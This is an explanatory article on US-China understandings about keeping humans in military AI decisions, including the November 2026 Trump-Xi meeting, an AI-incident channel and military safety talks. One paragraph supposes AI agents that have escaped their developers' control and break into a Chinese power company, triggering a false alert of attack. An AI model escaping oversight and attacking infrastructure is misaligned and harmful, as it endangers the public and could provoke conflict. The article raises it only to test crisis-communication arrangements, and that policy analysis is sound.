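President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding between the two sides that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

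Almost all the evidence for the understanding is Bessent's own account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says the governments have not yet decided which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough.

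Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. His criticism of the understanding is fair, since a commander who approved an attack because of a false alert would still fully comply with it.

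An earlier agreement is more relevant to false warnings. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical apart from the American use of "SI".

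The channel could help with one kind of false alert. Suppose AI agents that have escaped their developers' control break into a Chinese power company from American servers. Chinese monitoring software might well report an American attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how, in such a case, either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A call through the channel would give them a way to try. But the article also quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident and who staffs each end. A false forecast of a troop attack might not count as an incident, because the other side could not see that anything had gone wrong.

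The next China-US dialogue on AI, planned for November, was meant to work on such details. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, expected it to cover which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. The first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

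It is doubtful whether the second round took place on time. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave its date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, which suggests that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen five days earlier did not count as the second round. By 4 December there appeared to be no public report that the round had happened. The two governments may have held it quietly or postponed it.

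The armed forces' own contacts are probably more useful against a false warning of a conventional attack. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, and again in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a memorandum on preventing accidents is progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. A channel also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

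| Rule or agreement | Requires a person in the decision | Addresses false warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Yes | Only through testing of weapons |
| 2022 US policy on nuclear decisions | Yes | Partly, since it covers the information given to the president |
| Agreement of two kinds of sensor | No | Yes, for ballistic missiles |
| US intelligence directive on sourcing | No | Yes, if analysts follow it |
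| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes, for nuclear use | No |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Yes, according to Bessent | No |
| US-China AI-incident channel | No | Possibly, once it has clear terms |
| US-China military talks | No | Yes, mainly for encounters at sea and in the air |

Europe has had a more direct rule for decades. Under the Vienna Document, a state worried by unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. The document is an agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which do not include China. Ukraine used the procedure during the Russian build-up of April 2021 and again in February 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion. Russia gave no satisfactory explanation either time.
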